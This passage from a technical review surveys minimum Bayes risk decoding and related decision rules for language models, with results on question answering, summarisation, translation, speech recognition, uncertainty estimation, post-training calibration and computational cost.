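On TriviaQA, the choice of rule made little difference. Beam search gave a wrong answer 41.7% of the time and the Bayes rule 41.6%. With the two smallest models, beam search did better than the Bayes rule by 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points.

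A short factual reply can be worded in only a few ways, so the most probable text usually contains the most probable answer, and both Bayesian decision rules and maximum-probability decoding select it.

Mathematics problems have the same 0-1 loss, but the results are very different. In tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues, voting among sampled answers raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 percentage points over greedy decoding. The two tasks differ because far more texts lead to each answer when the model writes out its reasoning.

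### Questions with several answers

For questions with several correct answers, the Bayes rule lowered the Hamming loss by 10% to 18% compared with beam search across the four models. For Gemma 3 12B, the reduction was 11%. The lowest-risk sample from that model did no better than beam search, so the whole gain came from combining parts of different samples.

The F1 score of Gemma 3 12B stayed at 0.684, and the scores of the other three models rose by between 0.002 and 0.028. A lower Hamming loss doesn't always mean a higher F1. If the right answer is {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic}, the reply {Pacific, Atlantic, Indian, Southern} has a Hamming loss of 3, for one missing ocean and two wrong ones. The shorter reply {Pacific} has a loss of 2, but its F1 is 0.50, compared with 0.57 for the longer reply, because finding a second right item counts for more in F1.

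Tomov and colleagues also used these questions to test answers that are themselves probabilities. They asked each model how likely each possible answer was, and measured the KL divergence from reference probabilities. For Gemma 3 12B, averaging the 20 responses gave a divergence of 5.63, compared with 7.79 for beam search. The KL divergence penalises a response very heavily if it gives almost no probability to a likely answer. Averaging avoids the worst of these penalties because the average gives some probability to every answer that any response gave substantial probability.

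### Summaries

For summaries, the Hamming loss counts the factual relations that appear in the chosen summary or the reference but not in both. The Bayes rule keeps the relations found in at least half of the samples. It lowered this loss by 17% to 26% compared with beam search, depending on the model, and gave the highest AlignScore for all four models.

The F1 scores are less favourable to the Bayes rule. It beat beam search for every model, by 0.014 to 0.032, but always scored lower than at least one of greedy decoding and contrastive search. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so many true and relevant relations probably appear in fewer than half of the samples. The rule leaves these relations out, which makes the summary safer but less complete.

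The Bayes rule may therefore suit readers who care more about avoiding false statements than about full coverage. Tomov and colleagues had to turn the chosen relations back into text before computing AlignScore, and some of the improvement in that score may come from the plainer wording this produced.

### Larger gains when the answers vary

The differences between tasks also appear between questions within a task. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

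H = −Σ p(a | x) × ln p(a | x), summed over all answers a.

The entropy of the 20 sampled answers is zero if they are all the same and about 3.0 if they all differ. Tomov and colleagues found that the Bayes rule's improvement over beam search was largest for questions with high entropy. This pattern held for all four models on questions with several answers, and it also appeared in translation and in the questions about probabilities.

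If three samples all name the same ocean, every rule returns that ocean. In the earlier example, where each sample names a different ocean, returning any one of them has an expected Hamming loss of 4/3, compared with 1 for returning the empty set.

Some of the gain therefore comes from answering less, which helps the user only if they can do without the missing items.

### Marking the errors in a translation

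A model can also assess a translation by marking the wrong passages and labelling each as a minor or major error, so its output is a set of marked characters. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on this task, using translations that human raters had already marked. It compared the most probable sampled annotation with a majority vote and with MBR decoding under three utilities.

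The first utility compares only the total severity of the errors in two annotations. The second is F1, computed over the marked characters. Its serious flaw is that when a pseudo-reference marks no errors, every candidate that marks anything scores zero, whether it marks one comma or the whole sentence. The third utility, SoftF1, gives partial credit. In the same case, a candidate that marks 5 of 100 characters as minor errors still scores about 0.975.

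The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B with 256 samples. The first two columns measure how well the annotations rank translation systems and individual translations, compared with the human annotations.

| Rule | Ranking systems | Ranking translations | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable sample | 0.823 | 0.568 | 0.919 | 0.531 |
| Majority vote | 0.831 | 0.560 | 0.922 | **0.534** |
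| MBR, total severity | 0.843 | **0.579** | 0.898 | 0.328 |
| MBR, F1 | 0.844 | 0.569 | 0.923 | 0.532 |
| MBR, SoftF1 | **0.848** | 0.571 | **0.932** | 0.513 |

The utility based on total severity did best at ranking single translations but was poor at locating errors. Outputs chosen with it marked almost four times as many minor errors as the human raters did. SoftF1 did best on its own measure, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge favours it.

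The number of marked errors is a more neutral check. The human raters marked about 9,000 major errors, the most probable annotations contained 18,900, and the annotations chosen with SoftF1 contained 13,100. MBR decoding therefore reduced the model's tendency to mark too many errors but came far from eliminating it.

### Translation and human raters

For translation, Tomov and colleagues represented the texts as embeddings. With Gemma 3 12B, the best point was slightly closer to the human translation (a distance of 0.109) than the beam search output was (0.115). They used the sample closest to that point as the actual translation, and it scored the same on COMET as the beam search output.

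The sample closest to the best point is also the lowest-risk sample, because both rules pick the sample v with the largest inner product v·μ, where μ is the average of the sampled embeddings. Constructing the best point therefore has no advantage over ordinary MBR decoding if the system must return one of the samples.

Human ratings are the most important test in translation, because MBR decoding inflates scores on the metric it uses as its utility. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) used BLEURT as the utility, and human raters judged the chosen translations significantly better than those from beam search. Two years later, Kovacs and colleagues tested a stronger model and found that choosing translations by a single neural metric generally did not improve human ratings.

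More recent ratings come from WMT, a yearly translation competition. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report results for 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Eleven of the competing teams used MBR decoding. Human raters marked the errors in a selection of the systems' translations for 16 language pairs, and for 14 of those pairs they also scored each passage from 0 to 100.

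The systems with MBR decoding finished anywhere from first to last. For English into Chinese, Algharb came first with 88.4, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8) and a professional human translation (82.1). Laniqo, which also used MBR decoding, came last of the 19 entries that people rated, with 70.5. Algharb's model had 14 billion parameters and Laniqo's had 9 billion, and their training also differed, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. The ratings were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.23 between raters who scored the same English-to-Chinese passages.

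Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, reaching the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The organisers ran it with reasoning switched on and a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. Even with this simple rule, it outperformed most weaker models that used more elaborate decoding rules.

Some systems did much better on automatic metrics than in human ratings, as Kocmi and colleagues had warned when they published the preliminary ranking. In2x, another system with MBR decoding, came second by automatic metrics for both English into Japanese and Japanese into Chinese. In the human ratings, it ranked between 9th and 16th for the first pair and between 10th and 13th for the second. Training on metrics can have the same effect. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used metrics as a training reward, came first by automatic metrics in nearly every language pair but did considerably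 worse in the human ratings.

Two versions of Cohere's Command A model allow a closer comparison. The organisers tested the original model, and a competing team entered a version with further training, a reasoning step and MBR decoding. AutoRank is the organisers' combined automatic score, where 1 is the best.

| Language pair | Original: human score | WMT version: human score | Original: AutoRank | WMT version: AutoRank |
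|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 76.4 | **82.6** | 8.8 | **3.6** |
| English to Ukrainian | 84.0 | **86.3** | 7.4 | **3.9** |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 86.4 | **88.7** | 4.6 | **1.3** |
| English to Italian | 73.2 | **75.5** | 8.4 | **2.6** |
| Czech to German | **86.8** | 85.6 | 4.8 | **2.1** |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | **74.0** | 34.6 | 8.6 | **4.1** |

The new version scored higher on the metrics in all six pairs, and raters preferred it in four. Results fell sharply for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and that metrics which score a translation without a reference would probably miss this error. If most samples are in the wrong variety of Arabic, they also resemble each other, so MBR decoding can't correct the mistake.

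The usual utilities may also be growing less reliable. *North Small Translate* (2026), on Cohere's translation model, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings. Cohere evaluated translations with a large language model instead.

For WMT26, Wu and colleagues chose among candidate translations by pairwise votes. They produced the candidates by repeatedly asking the model to refine its earlier attempts, instead of drawing translations independently. This may produce better candidates, but they would make poor pseudo-references because they are no longer independent samples from the model.

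### Speech recognition

A recording usually has one correct transcription, but engineers judge speech recognisers by the share of words they get wrong, so a nearly correct transcription still scores well. In the older recognisers that Zhou, Schlüter and Ney tested, choosing each word by its total probability lowered the error rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2026) reports larger gains with newer systems, mainly versions of OpenAI's Whisper. The tests used up to 64 samples per recording, with BLEU as the utility. Jinnai avoided using word error rate as the utility because it was also the main measure of success.

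The table gives the percentage of wrong words on 2,620 clear English recordings from LibriSpeech. The first column shows the best result from beam sizes of 1, 5 and 20.

| Model | Best beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7 | 5.4 | **4.9** |
| Whisper medium | 5.9 | 4.4 | **4.0** |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | **2.9** |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | **3.3** |
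| S2T small | **4.2** | 5.1 | **4.2** |
| SeamlessM4T v2 large | 3.5 | 4.0 | **3.4** |

With the Whisper models, four samples were enough for MBR decoding to beat beam search at every beam size. With S2T and SeamlessM4T, which have different designs, beam search was better than MBR decoding with four samples and about equal to it with 64.

Some of Whisper's improvement may come from avoiding rare breakdowns. With greedy decoding, the medium model got more words wrong than the small one (8.7% compared with 6.7%), yet its transcriptions had better MetricX scores on average. A few very bad outputs could explain this. If a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, one recording can add hundreds of wrong words to the total but has a limited effect on the average MetricX score. MBR decoding would rarely choose such an output, because it resembles few of the other samples.

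The gain from MBR decoding grew with background noise, as expected from the link between entropy and gain. Jinnai added noise to 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. When the speech was 20 decibels louder than the noise, MBR decoding lowered the error rate by 1.1 percentage points, from 4.5% to 3.4%. When they were equally loud, it lowered the rate by 2.4 points, from 8.1% to 5.7%. When the noise was 20 decibels louder, it lowered the rate by 6.0 points, but more than half of the words were still wrong.

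The gains varied between languages. Without added noise, MBR decoding reduced errors by 23% in Indonesian and 21% in Hindi, but by only 3% in Thai. On three sets of Japanese recordings with noise as loud as the speech, it reduced errors by 2% to 5%. Jinnai also tested quieter noise on one of these sets, and the reduction was 5% to 8%.

Beam search was clearly better on one set of meeting recordings, AMI-IHM, with an error rate of 38.0% compared with 56.8% for MBR decoding. MBR's extra errors were concentrated in recordings of fewer than six words, many of them just "yeah" or "hmm". BLEU counts matching word sequences, so "yeah" scores zero if the pseudo-reference is "yes". When most comparisons score zero, the average utility is almost no help in identifying the best transcription. A utility based on matching characters might work better on such recordings.

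MBR decoding also needs samples that differ. Wav2Vec 2.0, an older kind of speech recogniser, estimates probabilities separately for each short slice of sound. These probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that sampling returned the same transcription as greedy decoding. Raising the temperature made the samples more varied but ruined their quality.

Even where MBR decoding improved transcription, it often failed to choose the best sample. On LibriSpeech with Whisper large-v3, greedy decoding got 4.2% of words wrong and MBR decoding got 3.3% wrong. Always picking the best of the 64 samples would have lowered the rate to 1.3%. Two methods that use a separate language model to choose among the samples did worse than greedy decoding, with error rates of 4.3% and 7.3%.

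### Speech translation

Jinnai also tested a version of Whisper that translates speech directly between English and Japanese. A sentence has many good translations, so MBR decoding should help more here than in transcription. Compared with the best beam search result, MBR decoding with 64 samples lowered the MetricX error score by 9% to 28% across two datasets and both translation directions. For transcription of clean LibriSpeech recordings, the reduction in error with the four Whisper models was 5% to 12%.

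BLEU also rose, from 18.7 to 22.5 for Japanese into English on one dataset, but BLEU was the utility used to choose the translations. The MetricX results are better evidence because MetricX was not used to choose them. However, no humans rated the translations, and the competition results show how much human ratings can differ from metric scores.

### The tasks compared

The gains in this table are relative to beam search, except for mathematics, where the comparison is with greedy decoding.

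| Task | Answer structure | Suitable loss | Observed gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | One short answer | 0-1 loss | Almost none | Extra computation for the same answer |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | One answer, many paths | 0-1 loss on the final answer | Up to 18 points on GSM8K | A common wrong answer wins the vote |
| Question with several answers | A set | Hamming loss, with weights for omissions | 10–18% lower loss, little change in F1 | Short or empty answers |
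| Summary | Relations between facts | Separate costs for false and missing facts | 17–26% lower loss, F1 higher by 0.01–0.03 | Missing facts that few samples mention |
| Translation | Many good wordings | Several metrics with different biases | Mixed in human ratings | Higher scores without better translations |
| Speech recognition | One sequence of words | Word or character errors | 13–32% fewer errors with Whisper on clear speech, about none with two other models | Very short recordings |
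| Speech translation | Many good wordings | Several metrics with different biases | 9–28% lower MetricX error | No confirmation from human raters |

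## Whether the model's spread of answers shows when it is likely to be wrong

Maximum-probability decoding depends only on which output is the most probable, so a change in the probabilities can leave its choice the same while changing the choice of a Bayesian rule, which uses the whole distribution. In the earlier example with four translations, text A (the meeting is cancelled) had a probability of 0.40, and three texts saying that the meeting will take place later shared the other 0.60. Suppose further training makes the model overconfident, as if it had squared every probability and rescaled the results. A's probability rises to 0.56, and maximum-probability decoding still returns A. MBR decoding previously returned B, one of the other three texts, but it now switches to A, which has an expected utility of 0.61 compared with 0.45 for B.

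A system can also use the spread of answers to decide whether to answer. If the sampled answers disagree, it could warn the user or pass the question to a person. This helps only if the answers tend to disagree when the model is wrong.

### Ignorance and several right answers

Samples can disagree because the model lacks the information to answer, as when three samples give three different birth years for the same composer. They can also disagree because the question has several right answers, so three samples that each name a different ocean bordering the United States may all be correct. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing information epistemic and uncertainty in the outcome itself aleatoric. In both examples, each answer gets a third of the votes, but only the disagreement over birth years suggests that the model is likely to be wrong.

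Tomov and colleagues separate the two by asking the model to state a probability for every possible answer, so that each sampled response is itself a distribution. The best response under the KL divergence is the average of these distributions, and its expected loss is

R = H(average distribution) − average of H(each sampled distribution),

where H is the entropy. In the earlier weather example, the average of the two responses has an entropy of 0.80 and the responses themselves have an average entropy of 0.78, so R is only about 0.03. The weather is uncertain, but the responses nearly agree on how uncertain it is. If one response gave sun a probability of 100% and the other gave rain 100%, each would have an entropy of zero and their average an entropy of 0.69, so R would be 0.69.

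### A lower bound on the model's error

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, t. With a symmetric loss, such as 0-1 loss or Hamming loss, the average loss of the model's sampled answers is

R(t) = Σ p(o | x) × L(t, o), summed over all answers o.

This is also the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and one that gives t all the probability. Nobody can compute R(t) without knowing t. But a Bayes rule finds the smallest value of R(a) over all possible answers a, and t is one of those answers. Tomov and colleagues therefore conclude that

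minimum of R(a) ≤ R(t).

In the arithmetic problem with five reasoning paths, the answer 15 had the smallest expected 0-1 loss, 0.45. A random sample from the model is therefore wrong at least 45% of the time, whatever the right answer is. It is wrong 45% of the time if 15 is right, 70% of the time if 12 is right, and always if no path reaches the right answer.

The bound applies to a random sample, not to the answer the system returns. If 15 is right, the system makes no error, even though the minimum Bayes risk is high. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports many such cases when models without instruction training wrote out their reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

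An answer can be wrong even when its minimum risk is low. If all five paths led to 12 and the right answer were 15, the minimum would be zero, and the bound would be true but useless. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found this happening on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. For every model they tested, a majority vote among 16 samples was less accurate than greedy decoding, because the samples converged on the misconception.

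The bound also requires a single right answer. If a question has three acceptable answers, each a different ocean, and the model names each a third of the time, the minimum 0-1 risk is 2/3 even though every sample is acceptable. The bound does apply if the question asks for the full set of oceans, because only one set is right.

### Deciding when to abstain

Suppose that passing a question to an expert incurs a loss of c. The system should then answer only if some answer has an expected loss below c. With 0-1 loss and c = 0.3, the most likely answer must have a probability above 0.7. Most benchmarks discourage abstaining because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, they give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer. This is equivalent to setting c to 1, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining.

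A fixed threshold such as 0.7 works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Ranking outputs from most to least reliable is easier, and most studies test only this. A common measure of ranking quality is the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, researchers discard outputs step by step, starting with those that have the highest estimated uncertainty, and measure the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is as good as one made with knowledge of the true quality, and 0 means it is no better than random.

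Tomov and colleagues tested minimum Bayes risk on four instruction-trained models against several other measures, including semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Averaged over the models, minimum Bayes risk ranked first for four of the five answer structures: sets, relations in summaries, embeddings of translations, and probabilities. For questions with a single short answer, it was competitive but not the best.

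Bayes risk has an advantage over entropy when some errors are worse than others. If half of the sampled star ratings are four and half are five, the entropy is 0.69 and the Bayes risk, here the lowest expected absolute error, is 0.5. If half are one and half are five, the entropy is still 0.69, but the Bayes risk is 2. This advantage disappears with single labels and 0-1 loss, where every wrong answer is equally bad.

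Daheim and colleagues used expected utility to decide which German sentences a system should translate into English. When they drew the candidates by sampling, quality rose as the system abstained on more sentences with low expected utility. This worked even with a single model, and better with several. With beam search candidates, the single-model method failed completely. Beam search tends to return near-copies of one text, so its outputs probably agree even when the model is uncertain. Pooling translations from separately trained models made the method work much better with beam search, because those models can produce different translations.

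### Agreement and probability together

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) combined agreement between samples with the model's own probability for the returned text, in a method they call CoCoA ("confidence and consistency-based approaches"). The probability gives the Bayes risk under 0-1 loss over whole texts, and the agreement gives the Bayes risk when the loss is one minus the similarity of two texts.

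Each signal misses something. A correct answer can have a low probability because the model could have worded it in many other ways, while a measure of agreement ignores the probabilities that the model has computed. CoCoA multiplies the two:

U(y) = u(y) × average of (1 − s(y, yᵢ)), over the samples yᵢ.

Here s is a similarity between 0 and 1, and u(y) is a measure of the model's uncertainty about y, such as −ln p(y | x). An answer with a probability of 0.5 and an average dissimilarity of 0.1 has a combined uncertainty of 0.07. Raising the dissimilarity to 0.6 increases this to 0.42, while lowering only the probability, to 0.05, increases it to 0.30. Both changes together increase it to 1.80.

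The table gives prediction rejection ratios for the greedy outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. Vashurin and colleagues measured quality with accuracy or AlignScore for answers, COMET for translations, and AlignScore for summaries.

| Uncertainty measure | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Probability of the text | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Agreement with samples | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
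| CoCoA, using both | **0.451** | **0.519** | **0.378** |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

CoCoA beat both of its parts on all three tasks for this model, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. For summaries, agreement alone was barely better than a random ranking with Llama and Mistral. Summaries may disagree because several outputs are valid rather than because the model lacks the information. CoCoA Light replaces the sampling with a small network that predicts the disagreement from the model's internal representation of its greedy output. This network can be trained without labelled answers.

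Multiplying worked better than adding. Comparing the returned text with the samples also worked better than averaging dissimilarity over all pairs of samples. Daheim and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, so the best way to measure agreement may depend on the task.

CoCoA fits the mathematical form of Bayes risk, but its loss is hard to interpret as harm to the user. A mistranslated dosage is equally harmful whether the model gave the text a high or low probability. The product is better understood as a way to combine two warning signs, low probability and disagreement among samples, and it misses errors that produce neither. If all the samples agree, U is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

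*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as a strong upper bound on what methods applied after generation can achieve, but Tomov and colleagues ranked minimum Bayes risk above CoCoA on four of their five structures. One reason is that they matched the loss to the task. Another may be that they used instruction-trained models, whereas Vashurin and colleagues used only base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The further training to follow instructions, called post-training, can make a model's probabilities less reliable.

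### Why base models are often calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the share of samples that give the most common answer matches the chance that this answer is right. This share is one minus the minimum Bayes risk under 0-1 loss, so they were also testing whether that risk matches the chance that the answer is wrong. They drew 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning, and ran more than 650 tests on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

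They offer an explanation based on the training objective. Suppose a model gives its most common answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average cross-entropy from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer.

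Written reasoning usually violates this condition, because the model cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On mathematics problems, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. A system that abstained when their vote shares were low would therefore reject many right answers that the vote had picked.

### Calibration after post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It often continues with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, or with reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. Many of the other instruction-trained models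 they tested were overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They calculated the expected calibration error by sorting the answer options into ten bands by the model's probability and averaging the gap between probability and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more options. The post-trained models in the table used their normal chat format.

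| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

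Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The chat format caused only a small part of the increase in calibration error. The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22 with the chat format and to 0.19 without it.

Tomov and colleagues used three of the same post-trained models (Gemma 3 4B and the two Qwen3 models), and their risk estimates still ranked outputs well. Poorly calibrated estimates can therefore still give a useful ranking. But a threshold such as 0.7 can't be taken literally, so developers should set it using questions with known answers.

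When asked how confident they are in an answer, models also tend to report more confidence if it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer as either their own or the user's, and found an average difference of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the question was put. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this bias without any retraining.

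The wording of the question also affects the model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found the chat version more sensitive to rewording. Sampling repeatedly with one wording may therefore miss uncertainty that sampling with several wordings would reveal.

### How rewards produce overconfidence

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between questions in a certain group. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

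0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. After training, all the samples say A, but A is still right only 60% of the time. The minimum Bayes risk has fallen from 0.4 to zero. The training has in effect built maximum-probability decoding into the model, so its distribution no longer represents what it has learned about the chances of each answer.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed such a change when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of the calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was there before this training.

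They also state that, unless the training rewards variety, the best solution gives all the probability to one correct text. This is true only if there is one correct text, because any division of the probability between two correct texts earns the full reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes models' settling on a few outputs when several are valid to the maximization of expected reward. But a wider spread over the valid outputs would earn just as much, so the cause is probably how training reaches a solution.

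Reinforcement learning need not damage calibration. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and rewarded the two separately. Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO, and calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes CREDO, which measures the model's confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that number directly. Both accuracy and calibration improved in mathematics and programming. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that using the model's own token-level confidence as the reward improved calibration with no loss of accuracy.

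A separate confidence estimate can help a system decide when to abstain, but it doesn't restore the variety among samples that MBR decoding and voting need.

### How much variety post-training removes

Karouzos and colleagues measured this variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how far apart the outputs' embeddings were. The "Think" version learned from reasoning written by two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the first stage of Think and then learned from a wider range of sources. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

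| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitating two similar teachers removed more variety than any other stage. Switching off Think's written reasoning didn't bring it back.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by repeating the measurement on correct outputs only. On mathematics, between 57% and 64% of the loss remained, so the correct outputs had also become less varied. On HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the lost variety there came from removing errors.

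A majority vote among 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its nearly identical outputs. But Think already solved 93% of the problems with greedy decoding, which left little room for improvement, and a vote doesn't benefit from variety among correct solutions that reach the same number. A comparison on algebra problems is more informative, because an RL-Zero version and Think with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% with greedy decoding. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero version and 7 for Think, whose correct outputs were half as varied.

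Post-training doesn't always narrow a model's outputs too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the target data on some datasets. Further supervised fine-tuning brought the variety of models' outputs closer to that of the target data, whether it had started too high or too low.

### What this means for each decision rule

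Overconfidence does little harm to maximum-probability decoding as long as the right output is still the most probable, and post-training often makes it so. But overconfidence makes the probability of the chosen output a poor warning of error.

MBR decoding and voting lose their advantage as the samples become more alike. They can still help where the samples differ, as voting did for the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500. Drawing more samples from an overconfident model does not reduce the model-error term in the regret bound.

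Rules that average over intents or strategies depend most directly on calibrated probabilities, as Qwen3-14B's overconfident review scores showed. Averaging over model weights can restore some disagreement, but not if all the models learned the same mistake from the same data.

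## What the extra samples cost and what they buy

Greedy decoding generates one output. Rules based on sampling generate M outputs and must then choose among them. Voting takes about one step per output to extract its final answer, and best-of-N takes about one to score it. MBR decoding over texts compares every output with every other, which takes about M² comparisons. For many structured answers, the methods of Tomov and colleagues take only about M steps. When the answer is a set, for example, they count how many sampled sets contain each item. These methods first have to convert every text into its structure, which for some tasks requires another language model.

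| Rule | M = 20: outputs | M = 20: steps to choose | M = 100: outputs | M = 100: steps to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voting or best-of-N | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayes rule over structures | 20 | 20, plus 20 conversions | 100 | 100, plus 100 conversions |
| MBR over texts | 20 | 400 | 100 | 10,000 |

Going from 20 to 100 samples requires five times as much generation and 25 times as many comparisons. It reduces the sampling error by only 55%, based on the rate given by Ichihara and colleagues, in which error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

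If one output takes time g to generate and one comparison takes time c, MBR decoding takes M × g + M² × c. Scoring takes longer than generation once M exceeds g/c. Two studies that used the same version of COMET as the utility allow a rough estimate of that point. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, timed a small translation model with 1,024 samples per sentence. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, timed three language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters with 512 samples. Dividing their times by the number of samples and comparisons gives these estimates per passage:

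| Models | M = 20: generation | M = 20: scoring | M = 100: generation | M = 100: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation model, 2024 | 0.09 s | 0.01 s | 0.47 s | 0.22 s |
| Large language models, 2026 | 2.1 s | 0.002 s | 10.5 s | 0.05 s |

Real times for small M would be somewhat longer, because small batches use the hardware less efficiently. Scoring starts to take longer than generation at about 200 samples in the first case and about 20,000 in the second. With a language model as the judge, scoring again takes a lot of compute. In the tests by Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, MBR decoding with 30 responses required 30 × 29 = 870 ratings per request.

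### Making fewer comparisons

The first methods for speeding up MBR decoding reduced the amount of scoring. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, observed that a candidate with a poor average over a few pseudo-references is unlikely to win after many more. With COMET as the utility, their system first scores about 256 candidates against eight pseudo-references. It then draws eight times from those eight at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the averages from the utilities it already has. After 500 such resamples, it drops any candidate that matched or beat the current leader in no more than 1% of them. It then doubles the number of pseudo-references and repeats the test until one candidate is left or it has used 256 pseudo-references.

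In German-to-English translation, pruning cut the number of comparisons per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831 without changing the average COMET score of 78.37. The pruned and standard methods chose the same translation for 85% of the sentences. When they differed, bilingual readers preferred the standard choice in 48 cases and the pruned choice in 42, with 35 ties. But the time for 100 sentences fell only from 398 to 211 seconds, because generating the texts and computing their embeddings still took almost 200 seconds. Beam search took 27 seconds for the same number of sentences.

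Vamvas and Sennrich reduced the comparisons further by combining the pseudo-references into one. COMET turns each text into an embedding and computes its score from the embeddings of the candidate, the reference and the source. They average the embeddings of all the pseudo-references and score each candidate once against this average, so N candidates need N scores instead of N². The result is an approximation because COMET feeds the embeddings through another neural network. It would be exact if the utility were an inner product, because a candidate's inner product with the average equals the average of its inner products with each pseudo-reference.

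The table gives their averages over four translation directions, with BLEURT as an independent measure of quality.

| Method | BLEURT | Scoring time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 73.17 | – | 0.2 s |
| Standard MBR | 74.93 | 23.1 s | 27.9 s |
| Averaged reference | 74.67 | 1.1 s | 5.9 s |
| Averaged reference, then standard MBR on the best 20 | 74.87 | 1.5 s | 6.3 s |

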